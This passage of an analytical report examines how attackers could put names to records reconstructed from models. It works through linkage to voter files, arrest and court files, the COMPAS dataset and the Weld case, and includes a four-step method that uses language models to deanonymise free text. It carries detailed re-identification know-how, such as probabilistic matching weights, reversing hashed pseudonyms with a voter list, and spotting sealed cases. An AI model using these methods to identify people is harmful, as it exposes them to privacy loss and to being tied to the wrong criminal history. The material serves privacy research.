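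Most of these combinations include the name, so an attacker with a nameless row can't use them. The only set of three without a name is address, birth date and sex, and a rebuilt row may have a ZIP code but no house number. If any of these fields is wrong, the attacker has no second combination to try. The error may also be in the voter file. Ansolabehere and Hersh found 5,196 Texans with a birth date of 1 January 1900, evidently a placeholder.

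### Probabilistic matching

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a more error-tolerant method in 1969. Each field that agrees adds to a score and each field that differs subtracts from it, so one error doesn't rule out a match. Researchers still use it, as Chaudhary (2026) did in *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale*, a study of North Carolina voters.

The size of each addition or subtraction depends on two probabilities. One, called m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. The other, called u, is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. The weights are:

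agreement: log₂(m / u)

disagreement: log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records describe the same person. Adding the weights assumes that an error in one field doesn't make an error in another more likely.

Suppose Harlow County has 100,000 adults, spread evenly over four ZIP codes, 80 birth years and two sexes. Two different people then have a 1 in 80 chance of sharing a birth year and a 1 in 4 chance of sharing a ZIP code. The values of m below are invented and allow for reconstruction errors, typing mistakes and people moving house.

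| Field | m | u | If it agrees | If it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 50% | +1.0 | −4.6 |
| Birth year | 95% | 1.25% | +6.2 | −4.3 |
| Day and month of birth | 90% | 0.27% | +8.4 | −3.3 |
| ZIP code | 90% | 25% | +1.8 | −2.9 |

Now compare the rebuilt row with Mina's entry in the voter file. She has moved since the clinic collected her data, so the voter file has her in ZIP code 00418. Sex, birth year, and day and month agree, but the ZIP code doesn't:

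1.0 + 6.2 + 8.4 − 2.9 = 12.7

Before comparing any fields, the attacker has no reason to favour Mina over the other 99,999 adults. It takes 16.6 doublings to turn odds of 1 in 100,000 into even odds, so a sensible threshold is 16.6. Mina's score is 3.9 points short, which leaves about a 6 per cent chance that the row is hers, so the attacker would reject the correct match.

If she had stayed in 00417, the score would be 17.4 and the match would have about a 64 per cent chance of being right. Even when every field agrees, the match is wrong more than a third of the time, because in a county this large someone else may easily have the same details. The chance rises to about 79 per cent if 70 per cent of adults are on the list and the attacker has checked that no other name on it fits. Most of the remaining doubt comes from adults who aren't on the list.

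A higher threshold makes the claimed matches more accurate but yields fewer of them. The attacker can estimate u from how common each value is in the voter file. Estimating m is harder without known matches, although software can estimate it from patterns of agreement across many pairs, as Chaudhary's did. A more refined version gives more weight to rare values, so sharing a ZIP code with 900 residents counts for more than sharing one with 25,000.

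### How much detail is enough

Most of the weight in that example came from the birth date. ZIP code 00417 has 25,000 adults, or about 156 for each combination of birth year and sex. Mina is alone on her full birth date if none of the other 155 women born in 1979 has her birthday:

(364/365)¹⁵⁵ ≈ 0.65

So about 65 per cent of adults in the ZIP code share their birth date and sex with no one else there. The table shows how this share changes when the attacker has less detail.

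| What the attacker knows | Average number of adults who fit | Share of adults who are alone |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date, sex, ZIP code | 1.4 | 65% |
| Birth date, sex, county | 2.7 | 18% |
| Month and year of birth, sex, ZIP code | 14 | Almost none |
| Birth year, sex, ZIP code | 156 | Almost none |
| Five-year age band, sex, ZIP code | 781 | Almost none |

The match therefore depends heavily on the quality of the reconstruction. If the attacker learns from a random forest only that Mina is in her forties, more than 1,500 candidates remain in her ZIP code, even if the attacker is certain of the rest of the row. An error of one day in her birth date is worse in one respect, because it can point to a different woman.

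Real populations are not spread evenly. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, gives the example of a ZIP code near Harvard with about a thousand 20-year-old men, only about 6 per cent of whom would have a birthday that no one else in the group shared. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that up to 87 per cent of people in the United States were unique on birth date, sex and ZIP code, and Philippe Golle later estimated 63 per cent.

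Ansolabehere and Hersh measured uniqueness in a file of 7.9 million Texans who had recently voted. Birth year, sex and ZIP code singled out only 0.42 per cent of them, probably mostly very old people or residents of very small ZIP codes. Name and birth date singled out 99.6 per cent, while first and last name alone singled out only about half. The most common name, Maria Garcia, belonged to 1,914 voters.

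The file left out adults who had never registered and registered voters who hadn't cast a ballot recently. If it had included them, some of the 0.42 per cent would have shared their birth year, sex and ZIP code with someone else. This hardly matters for that combination, because the share is already tiny.

### Differences between states

Benitez and Malin, in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, used the same birthday arithmetic to estimate the risk in every state. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has a standard called Safe Harbor that lets a hospital share records freely after removing 18 kinds of detail. The researchers assumed that birth year, sex, race and state remain in these records. A second standard, the Limited Dataset, allows full birth dates and counties, but recipients must sign an agreement on how they will use the data.

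They first assumed an attacker who knows the name and details of everyone in the state. Depending on the state, 10 to 60 per cent of people would be unique in a Limited Dataset, compared with 0.01 to 0.25 per cent under Safe Harbor.

They then gave the attacker only the fields in each state's voter file, as surveyed in 2008. In Ohio, county, birth date, sex and race together singled out 18.7 per cent of people, but the voter file gave only county and birth year, which singled out 0.002 per cent. The Texas voter file had every field that a Limited Dataset would contain, so it was as useful as complete knowledge. There the attacker could expect to name 36.9 per cent of the population correctly. This figure includes lucky guesses, so someone who shares their details with one other person counts as half a success.

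The researchers also divided the price of each state's file by the number of correct matches an attacker could expect if the dataset covered the whole state. For a Limited Dataset, Virginia's free file would yield about 3.2 million matches, and New Hampshire's would yield ten, at $827 each. Under Safe Harbor, North Carolina's free file would yield 1,431 matches, while a single match in West Virginia would cost $17,000.

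These estimates assume that the voter file includes every patient, so they are upper limits. The prices and access rules are from 2008 and the population figures from 2000, so the exact amounts are out of date. The gap between states is likely to remain, since the voter files in the Commission's 2023 list still range from including full birth dates to including none.

### Alone on the list but not in the population

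Even if only one voter fits a record, residents missing from the voter file may fit it too, so the match could be to the wrong person.

Suppose 700 of every 1,000 adults in Mina's ZIP code are registered, and the attacker holds a correct, nameless record for all 1,000. Using the same birthday arithmetic, the results would be:

- **About 520 correct names.** These people are registered, and no other registered voter has their birth date and sex.
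- **About 66 wrong names.** These people are not registered, but exactly one registered voter in the ZIP code has the same details. The attacker names that voter.
- **About 414 without a single match.** Either no registered voter fits or several do.

The attacker would claim 586 matches, of which about 89 per cent would be correct. The attacker could not tell from the voter file which 66 were wrong, because exactly one name fits each record. Barth-Jones notes that, in general, when one person with the same details is missing from the list, a match has at most a 50 per cent chance of being correct.

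### Governor Weld's hospital record

The most famous linkage attack depends on this point. In May 1996 William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, collapsed at a graduation ceremony and spent a night in hospital. The state's Group Insurance Commission had given researchers hospital data on state employees with the names removed. Sweeney, then a graduate student, set out to find Weld's record.

Barth-Jones quotes the version of the story popularized by the law professor Paul Ohm, in which Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney then sent the governor his own medical record.

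Barth-Jones objects that the voter list had 54,805 names, while Cambridge had about 99,000 residents. Some of the missing residents were children, but about 35 per cent of the city's adults were also missing, and any of them could have shared Weld's birth date. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in his ZIP code. From this Barth-Jones calculates a 62 per cent chance that Weld was the only one with his birthday, or 66 per cent if there were 150 such men. He concludes that the voter match alone had about a one in three chance of being wrong.

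That estimate looks too pessimistic, even on Barth-Jones's own assumptions. It counts all 174 men as people who might have shared Weld's birthday, but the attacker could already rule out the registered ones using the voter list. If 35 per cent were unregistered, only about 61 men could have shared his birthday without the attacker seeing it, and the chance that none did is about 85 per cent. Even if one did, there would still have been a 50 per cent chance that the record was Weld's.

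Barth-Jones argues more convincingly that the certainty of the match came from sources other than the voter list. Newspapers had reported Weld's admission date, hospital, tests and influenza diagnosis, which anyone could check against the hospital data. The attacker also knew in advance that Weld was a state employee and had been in hospital. Nobody has published the details of Mina's treatment, so an attacker who found a single matching name for her row could not confirm it in the same way.

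The case influenced HIPAA's rules, which now stop hospitals from publishing full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes under Safe Harbor. Barth-Jones calculates that Weld would now be one of about 7,300 men of his age in the larger area the rules allow a hospital to name. In a 2011 test for the US health department, researchers tried to match about 15,000 hospital records, prepared under these rules, to an expensive commercial file. The hospital system confirmed two matches.

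### The Personal Genome Project

Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013), in *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, tested the same kind of attack on many people. The project asks volunteers to publish their DNA and medical histories online under a code number. Of the 1,130 profiles public in September 2011, 579 included a birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code.

The researchers bought a sample of voter registrations for those ZIP codes from a data broker. By comparing it with official totals in Massachusetts, they estimated that it included 72 per cent of registered voters. They also searched a public records website and extracted names from files that volunteers had uploaded, some of which had the volunteer's name in the filename. The project's staff, who knew the volunteers' real names, then checked the results.

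| Source of the name | Profiles with a single name | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter data | 130 | 9 | 93% |
| Public records website | 156 | 20 | 87% |
| Uploaded files | 103 | 19 | 82% |

Together the three methods gave names for 241 profiles, or 42 per cent. Of these names, 84 per cent were right, or up to 97 per cent if nicknames count as matches, such as "Jim" for "James". The uploaded files don't test linkage, because they already included the volunteers' names.

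The voter match had high precision but low recall. It gave the right name for 121 of 579 people, about one in five. If 71 per cent of adults are registered, the broker's sample covered about half of all adults, and by the arithmetic used for Mina's ZIP code, the match should have given the right name for about four people in ten. Sweeney and colleagues suggest several reasons why the result was lower than uniqueness alone would predict, including data errors and people moving between the dates of the profile and the voter list.

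Most of the nine errors came from nicknames, so few of the matches may have identified the wrong person. The voter match would then be more accurate than the 89 per cent in the invented ZIP code. People who volunteer for genome research may be more likely than average to register to vote, which would leave fewer unlisted people who share a listed voter's details.

This test favoured the attacker. The volunteers had typed in their own birth dates and ZIP codes, while an attacker working from a model would have to reconstruct them and might introduce errors. The results therefore show what linkage can achieve when reconstruction is nearly perfect.

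### Once the attacker has a name

Matching two files is much easier when both contain names. SC Media's *Public voter data poses privacy risks, analysis finds* describes a 2026 study of the voter files of Travis County, Texas, and Robeson County, North Carolina, by the consultant Noah Kenney. Kenney matched 52 per cent of campaign contributors in federal records to an identifiable Texas voter, and found that name and ZIP code together single out a high percentage of voters.

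The 52 per cent is relevant to what an attacker could do after naming a row like Mina's. It does not estimate how often an attacker could name such a row, because federal contribution records already include the donor's name. Once an attacker has correctly matched Mina's name to the rebuilt row, her name and ZIP code may be enough to find her in other files, such as a list of political donations. In Robeson County, the voter file itself would often supply a phone number. If the first match was wrong, the attacker would collect all of this information about another woman.

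Kenney also found that the list of elections in which a person voted can single them out. Benitez and Malin note that a medical file is unlikely to include this history, so it doesn't help match a clinic's record. It could help match a deleted record from a polling company or a political campaign.

### How voter records age

The records that organisations delete may be years old, while the voter file an attacker buys is usually current. Chaudhary measured how quickly the two diverge, using 40 snapshots of the North Carolina voter file from November 2008 to November 2026. The state gives each voter a permanent number, so Chaudhary could follow people through address changes without matching names.

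It started with 3.6 million voters listed in 60 counties in November 2016 and checked how many were still at the same address in later files.

| Years later | Share of still-listed voters at the same address |
|---|---|
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 74% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 60% |
| 10 | 55% |

These percentages exclude people who had died, moved away or otherwise dropped off the list. After eight years, 72.8 per cent of the original voters were still on the list, so about 44 per cent were still listed at their old address.

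The true figures are probably lower because voter files are slow to record moves. When Chaudhary used later files to identify people who had already left, the share at the same address after two years fell from 88 to 76 per cent. The study also excluded large buildings and other housing where people move most often.

For an attacker with only a ZIP code, the decline is slower because many people move within the same area. As a worst case, suppose every move crosses a ZIP code boundary and the clinic collected Mina's data eight years ago. The chance that her ZIP code still agrees would then be 60 per cent instead of 90. In the earlier example, complete agreement would give a 54 per cent chance of a correct match, down from 64.

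Many entries in the Texas voter file may be out of date at any one time. The state had 19 million registered voters in October 2026 (Draeger-Mazer, 2026, *Texas voter registrations hit record 19 million*), and nearly 2 million were on its suspense list, which is for voters whose address officials have been unable to confirm. But being on the list doesn't prove that an address is wrong. Fornoff (2026, *Nearly 2 million Texans are on the voter suspense list*) had updated her registration and still ended up on it.

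An attacker can avoid much of this problem by using an old voter file. In the Personal Genome Project test, voter data from 2011 was more accurate than the public records website the researchers searched in 2013, because the profiles dated from 2006 to 2011. North Carolina publishes its past snapshots, so someone with a patient record from 2018 could match it to the 2018 list. The attacker would need to know roughly when the clinic collected the record, which a row rebuilt from a model may not show. North Carolina's files also give only age, so even with the right year's list, the attacker would find dozens of women who fit a patient like Mina.

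## Matching to arrest and court records

Arrest, jail and court files list dated events, such as the night a jail booked someone, whereas a voter file lists who lives where. A dated event can single a person out even if the attacker never learns their birth date.

Ray Pruett, like Mina Calloway, is fictional. On 8 August 2014 the Harlow County jail booked Ray, then 27, for driving with a suspended licence. The county trained a model on its defendants' records to predict whom the police would arrest again, and later deleted Ray's row. An attacker might reconstruct enough of that row to learn that it described a 27-year-old man booked on 8 August 2014. About 600 men in the county are 27, but the jail's log for that day may list only one of them.

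### What a date adds

Journalists have published the records of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, which make rough estimates possible. In 2013 and 2014 the county scored 11,757 people awaiting trial for their risk of reoffending, or about 16 a day, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* by ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reports that, of 7,214 of these people, 81 per cent were men and 42 per cent were in their twenties.

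If those shares held every day, a man of 27 would have about a 59 per cent chance of being the only man his age the county scored that day, and a woman of 45 would have about a 96 per cent chance of being the only woman her age. Young men are the hardest defendants to single out because there are so many of them.

Jail files can include the time a person entered, not just the date. Fabris and colleagues list 6,172 different jail-entry times for the 6,172 people in the standard cleaned version of the Broward data. Their tables contain some impossible figures, including more names than rows, so the exact count is doubtful. But a time recorded to the minute would distinguish nearly everyone booked into a jail.

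A jail log should list everyone the jail booked, whereas a voter file omits many adults. If the attacker knows that the row describes someone booked in Harlow County on a given day, and only one entry fits, they don't have to worry that the row describes an unlisted resident. The match could still be wrong because of false names, typing errors or entries that the county has since removed.

The method works only if the deleted record mentions an event that was also recorded publicly, as Ray's does. Mina's clinic record would help an attacker only if it included something like a hospital visit after a crash that the police also recorded. Researchers have matched hospital records to news reports of accidents in a similar way.

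### Who publishes the files

Sheriffs and police departments post arrest logs and jail rosters, court clerks post case files, and state prison departments post lists of inmates. *Online Criminal Records Impose 'Digital Punishment' on Millions* (Cipriano, 2021) describes a study of 200 such websites by Sarah Lageson, Elizabeth Webster and Juan Sandoval. The sites contained photographs, home addresses and birth dates. The researchers estimated that police departments put 101 million arrest records online over ten years, 45.7 million of them with booking photographs, and that state criminal courts add more than 147 million records over the same period.

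One study scored each state from 0 to 25 for how much it disclosed. Florida scored highest, at 21, and New Hampshire lowest, at 2.5. About a third of the police departments kept personal details online after the person had left custody. Private websites also copy the records, and those copies can stay up indefinitely.

### Open police data

Some police files deliberately leave out names. In 2015 the White House launched the Police Data Initiative, which encouraged departments to publish data on stops, shootings by officers and other use of force. By May 2016, 53 jurisdictions had signed up. That month the chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote about the risk to crime victims in *Open Police Data Re-identification Risks* (Cranor, 2016). The piece gives an expert's personal views, not formal government guidance.

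Cranor looked at what several cities had already published. One gave complainants' names, addresses and ages. Another removed the names but kept detailed locations, and a third removed the name and house number but kept the street. Cranor asks how many 37-year-old women live on the 700 block of Mulberry Street. On a block with 75 residents, half of them women and with ages spread evenly over 80 years, a 37-year-old woman has about a 63 per cent chance of being the only one. On a block of high-rise flats with 800 residents, her chance is below 1 per cent. A rule that works in a city centre may therefore expose people in the suburbs.

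Replacing names with numbers also has weaknesses. If a department always uses the same number for the same person, identifying that person in one record identifies them in all the others. Departments often compute the number from the name with a hash function, a program that always turns the same input into the same output. An attacker can run a long list of names, such as a voter file, through the same function and see which name produces the number.

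Cranor does not estimate how many victims an attacker could name. In one of the examples, from outside policing, an analyst matched photographs of celebrities getting in and out of New York taxis to published trip data, and identified 11 trips out of 173 million. The number was low mostly because there were so few photographs, and someone with a voter file has far more to match against.

### How the Broward dataset came about

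COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of committing another crime. To test whether the scores were biased against Black defendants, ProPublica needed to know what each defendant had done after being scored, information that no single agency held.

ProPublica filed a public records request with the sheriff and obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. It then downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and joined them to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. It got jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state's website. To match each score to the arrest that led to it, the journalists looked for a case within 30 days of the assessment.

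This linkage resembles what an attacker would do, except that it started from names and had a public purpose. In May 2016 ProPublica published the joined table on GitHub. The version researchers use most follows defendants for two years and has 7,214 rows and 53 columns, according to the textbook chapter *Predicting Crime*.

Those columns include each defendant's name, date of birth, court case number, arrest date, and times of entering and leaving jail. The names are next to the criminal histories, so an attacker with this file does not need to match it to other records. This is why Fabris and colleagues call re-identification "trivial". They found the dataset in 81 of the 558 articles on algorithmic fairness they surveyed, second only to UCI Adult.

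### What the cleaned copies keep

Few of those researchers train a model on names. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives 6,172 rows after the usual cleaning. Most copies also drop columns. The table compares the original two-year file with three reduced versions, from AIF360 (IBM's toolkit for testing models for bias), mlr3fairness (a similar R package, 2023) and *load compas data* (a short script on GitHub). All four keep sex, race and the number of prior offences.

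| Version | Name, birth date, case number | Age | Time in custody | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original two-year file | Yes | Exact | Times in and out | Description, and felony or misdemeanour |
| IBM toolkit | No | Exact | No | Description, and felony or misdemeanour |
| R package | No | Exact | Length of stay | Felony or misdemeanour |
| Script | No | Age band | No | Felony or misdemeanour |

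Matching the reduced versions is not trivial in the same way, since they contain no names. But every column the IBM toolkit keeps is also in the named file, so an attacker can match a row back to it. The cleaned data contains 390 different charge descriptions. A 58-year-old woman with seven prior offences and an unusual charge would probably match only one named row, while a 24-year-old man with no prior offences and a charge of battery, the most common one, might match several.

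Some copies keep day counts, which are also revealing. A copy on OpenML, a public library of datasets, has 531 different values for the number of days between a defendant's arrest and risk assessment. The gap is about a day for most defendants, but the few with a gap of several months stand out.

An attack on a model would end with the same matching step. Ferry and colleagues rebuilt Florida defendants' rows from a random forest, but the rows had no names, so an attacker would have to match them to a fuller file to identify the defendants. A row with only the script's five columns would match many defendants.

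Matching to a different file would be harder. Criminal Justice Datasheets, a set of descriptions of crime datasets, points out that the Broward data includes only charges from that county. Someone with two arrests there and three elsewhere in Florida would have a lower count in the dataset than in a statewide record, so a strict match on arrest count would fail.

Dropping the columns does not always remove the names. If ProPublica's table is not already on the user's computer, the script downloads and saves the whole file, including the names, and then uses only five columns.

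### A date that gives away the outcome

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in the two-year files. ProPublica collected arrests up to 1 April 2016, so it could follow someone for two years only if the county had scored them by 1 April 2014. It correctly removed people scored after that date who had not been rearrested, but it kept those who had.

| Date of the COMPAS assessment | Not arrested again | Arrested again |
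|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 April 2014 | 3,743 | 2,473 |
| After 1 April 2014 | 0 | 998 |

Barenstein was concerned with how the extra 998 people affected the statistics. They raised the two-year re-arrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but hardly changed the error rates on which ProPublica had based its accusation of bias.

The mistake also affects privacy. If Ray were in this file with an assessment date of 9 August 2014, an attacker could tell from the date alone that the police had arrested him again, without seeing the column that records the outcome. For someone assessed before the cut-off, the best guess without further information would be "not arrested again", which is right about 60 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew when the jail had booked Ray would only need to learn whether he was in the file. Someone assessed after the cut-off who appears in ProPublica's full file but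 not in the two-year one probably had no new arrest.

The reduced versions above omit the assessment date, which prevents this inference. A model trained on uncorrected rows would still learn an inflated re-arrest rate. Barenstein corrected the problem by deleting the 998 rows, but that does not change copies people have already downloaded. ProPublica had issued no official correction when Fabris and colleagues looked.

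### Records that a court seals later

A court can seal a record to hide it from the public or expunge it by ordering its erasure, but neither order removes copies that people have already downloaded. Cranor warns that anyone who downloads a dataset may pass it on, and that there may be little or no legal recourse.

Even the agencies' own pages can stay online after an expungement order. The Collateral Consequences Resource Center, which tracks state expungement laws, notes in its introduction to Cipriano's article the study's conclusion that police records may stay freely available indefinitely despite laws requiring automatic expungement.

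ProPublica copied the Broward clerk's records as they stood in the spring of 2016. If a court sealed one of those cases in 2018, the clerk's website would drop it, but the table on GitHub would keep it unless ProPublica edited the file. Fabris and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone told the defendants about the dataset, asked for their consent or gave them a way to withdraw. Researchers still use the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) tests its method on it.

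Sealing can even draw attention to a record. An attacker who compares a 2016 copy of the court records with the clerk's website today can list the cases that have disappeared, just as an attacker with two versions of a model can work out whose record was deleted. Some cases will have disappeared for other reasons, such as a corrected case number, but the list would also include the sealed ones.

An attacker without an old copy of the jail log can match a reconstructed record to the wrong person. Suppose the Harlow County jail booked two 27-year-old men, Ray and Leon Marsh, on 8 August 2014, and a court later sealed Ray's case. Today's log would show only Leon, so an attacker who reconstructed Ray's row and matched it to the log would find Leon as the only match.

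Organisations that want to comply can also struggle to find the right record. Suppose a university holds the IBM toolkit's version and learns that a court has sealed Ray's case. Its copy has no names or case numbers to search, so it would have to match the copy to the named file, as an attacker would. If Ray's row looks like several others, the university could not tell which one to delete.

### How often the matching goes wrong

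Fingerprints can be used to check matches because they stay the same when a person changes or falsifies a name. *An Evaluation of Demographic Matching of Criminal History Records* used 10,000 New York arrests for which fingerprint cards had established each person's identity. The researchers searched for these people by name and other details, using both exact rules and looser ones that tolerate misspellings. The share of people they found and the share of false matches both "changed dramatically" with the rules. People under arrest have a reason to give a false name, and the state's file contains whatever they told the police.

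Gross and Mueller-Smith (2020), in *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records*, measured the problem in court records from Harris County, Texas, and state prison records. Both systems give each person a number tied to their fingerprints but keep the name and birth date as a clerk typed them each time. The court file had 1.32 million people and 1.72 million different combinations of name and birth date.

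One study compared ten methods for deciding whether two entries belonged to the same person. For most of them, 92 to 94 per cent of the claimed matches were right. The methods differed more in the share of true matches they found, which ranged from 72 to 88 per cent. A simple rule requiring exact agreement on five of six parts of the name and birth date was precise but missed many people. The best method, a random forest trained on a million pairs, found 12 to 13 percentage points more of the true matches than the simple rule.

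Training a model on 5,000 pairs that people had sorted by hand did not solve the problem, since the model was about as cautious as the simple rule. The reviewers had paid too much attention to names and too little to birth dates, the most informative field. The simple rule worked worst for groups such as women, who more often change their surname, and Hispanic people.

Two further tests suggest that these error rates are not peculiar to Texas courts:

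- **Prisoners in other states.** The researchers took 330,756 people who were in prison in nine other states on 1 July 2017. Nobody can be in two prisons at once, so every match within the list had to be false. The method produced 2,001 of them.
- **Washington voters.** It matched 7.6 million registration records from 2008 and 2012 with 92 per cent precision and 88 per cent recall, using each voter's permanent number as the check.

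All of these tests matched records that had names in both datasets, so their results apply once an attacker has put a name to a rebuilt row and looks it up in an arrest file. A row like Ray's has no name, so misspellings can't disrupt the match, but it also gives the attacker less information to match on.

In a random sample of 400 cases, ProPublica found that typing mistakes in names or birth dates had attached the wrong criminal record to 3.75 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.8 points either way. If that rate holds for all 11,757 people in the table, between about 230 and 650 of them are listed with someone else's history. An attacker who reconstructed one of those rows exactly and matched it to the right name would still have the wrong criminal history for that person.

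### What a wrong match does to the person named

If an attacker matches 10,000 people to arrest files and 93 per cent of the matches are right, the other 700 people appear to have someone else's criminal record. Cipriano reports that such information can cause people to lose loans, professional licences, jobs, education and housing.

A correct match can also mislead. According to the study Cipriano describes, 92 per cent of states post some records from before any conviction. Prosecutors may drop a serious charge after an arrest, and someone who finds only the arrest record may assume guilt.

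When an attacker matches someone to the wrong record, that person also has trouble correcting the error. Ray could ask a court to seal his case, but Leon has no such remedy for the re-arrest wrongly attached to him, because the county's files about him are accurate. The mistake exists only in the attacker's file, which Leon may never learn about.

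## Matching free text with language models

Suppose an attacker compares two versions of the clinic's language model and recovers the nurse's note about Mina Calloway instead of her table row. The nurse wrote that Calloway gave up driving in June and that her sister brings her in from the bakery, but a voter file records neither detail. A post under Calloway's own name on a local forum might identify her: "No licence any more, so Jo drops me off after the morning bake." The methods for matching tables would not connect the note to the post, because the two share no columns and almost no words.

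### Matching film ratings

Researchers could already match data much messier than a voter file. Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers without their names. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) used the Internet Movie Database, a public film site, to find the Netflix records of known users. Those records revealed the users' apparent political preferences.

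Their method looks for films that two people rated similarly at about the same time, and gives more weight to obscure ones. In one version of the formula, a film that c people have rated gets the weight 1 / log(1 + c), so a film with 10 ratings counts nearly four times as much as one with 10,000. The method still works when some ratings and dates are wrong, but both files must consist of films, ratings and dates.

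Language models do better than classical matching even on this kind of data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, language models that can use tools over many steps, on the Netflix problem. When the attacker had the least information, the agents identified 79.2 per cent of people, against 56.0 per cent for classical matching. The gap is much wider on free text, because classical matching identifies almost nobody there.

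### From a text to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, describe a method with four steps that works on raw text.

First, a language model reads everything a person has written and lists the details that could help identify them, such as a city, a job or an unusual hobby. From Mina's note, it would list "woman, recently stopped driving, sister works at a bakery". The attacker repeats this for every candidate.

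In the second step, another model turns each list of details into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The attacker keeps the candidates whose embeddings are closest to the note's. This takes little enough compute to run on tens of thousands of people, but it often doesn't rank the true match first. In one test, the true match came first about 60 per cent of the time and was in the top 15 about 80 per cent of the time.

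A language model then compares the shortlisted candidates and picks the most likely one. The attacker could connect "the morning bake" with the bakery at this step. In two of the tests, a stronger model also checked the chosen candidate.

Finally, the checking model gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker drops those below a threshold. An attacker with many targets can instead rank the proposed matches by having a model compare them two at a time, then keep the highest-ranked ones.

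### Three tests with known answers

Nobody can easily check a guess about a truly anonymous account, so the researchers used accounts whose owners or histories they already knew:

- **Hacker News and LinkedIn.** They found 987 people whose profile on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to their page on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts, they tried to find each person's account among about 89,000.
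- **Reddit film forums.** They took 9,781 people who had posted both in Reddit's main film forum and in a smaller one, and treated the two sets of posts as two different people. Everyone had mentioned at least one film in both places.
- **Reddit before and after.** They split the comments of 5,000 people into an earlier and a later half, at least a year apart, and added the later comments of 5,000 other people as decoys.

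The table shows the best recall for each test. For the older method, the researchers turned the text into columns, such as employers, cities or film ratings, and then ran an adapted version of the Netflix attack.

| Test | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film forums | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
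| Reddit before and after | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

The study's headline figure of up to 68 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision matches the result of an easier version of the first test, with only 1,000 candidates.

Recall depends heavily on how much a person has written. In the film test, the attack found 3 per cent of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. A single line from a nurse is closer to the one-film case.

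The test subjects were also easier to find than most anonymous people. Someone who links to their LinkedIn page isn't trying to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account may resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. Lermen and colleagues accept that this may inflate recall, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar in real attacks. That is doubtful for short texts, which give the model less evidence to rule out a wrong candidate.

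The Hacker News test also starts with a named person and looks for the anonymous account, which is the reverse of an attack on a deleted note. In a separate test, AI agents worked in the same direction as such an attack, searching the web for the owners of 338 anonymised Hacker News accounts. They named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at one to four dollars per account. These accounts also came from people who had linked to LinkedIn.

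### When the pool of candidates grows

The researchers repeated the Hacker News test with pools of different sizes. They forecast the last two rows by drawing a straight line through the results on a logarithmic scale.

| Candidates | Recall at 90% precision, search only | Recall at 90% precision, search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 63% |
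| 89,000 | 27% | 55% |
| 1 million (forecast) | 12% | 45% |
| 100 million (forecast) | 0% | 27% |

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) offers a way to check forecasts like these. Its model predicts correctness, the share of people an attacker would match correctly if the attacker always guessed.

In the simplest case, every combination of details is equally common. With d combinations and n people, correctness is:

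(d / n) × (1 − (1 − 1/d)ⁿ)

Suppose the attacker knows only Mina's birth date and sex and has a complete list of residents. Eighty birth years, 365 days and two sexes make 58,400 combinations. The attacker would match 98 per cent of people correctly in a town of 2,500, 81 per cent in a ZIP code of 25,000, 48 per cent in a county of 100,000 and 6 per cent in a city of a million. These figures include lucky guesses among people who share a birth date and sex.

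Some people have details so rare that they stay identifiable in an enormous population, so correctness can fall much more slowly as the population grows than it would if everyone's details were equally revealing. The model therefore describes each matching method by its entropy, which measures how much the details reveal on average, and its tail complexity, which measures how common very unusual people are. Two results from small tests are enough to estimate both. If a method is right for 99 per cent of people in a group of 100 and 80 per cent in a group of 1,000, the model predicts about 21 per cent in a group of 10,000.

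The researchers tested these forecasts against 476 sets of results. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error when they forecast results for a population larger than the one they had measured.

| Forecast for a population | Matching on fixed columns | Matching by machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 5 points | 10 points |
| 100 times larger | 12 points | 18 points |
| 1,000 times larger | 29 points | 23 points |

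How well a small study's results apply to larger populations therefore depends on what the attacker matches. Identifying authors by their writing style works well in small groups but is forecast to fail quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people, based on tests with no more than 500 authors. For a face-recognition system tested on a million faces, the model predicts that a single photograph would correctly identify 62 per cent of people in the world. Location data also remains identifying in large populations. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, estimate that four known points would single out 93 per cent of people in a dataset of 60 million, although the lower limit they can prove is 22 per cent.

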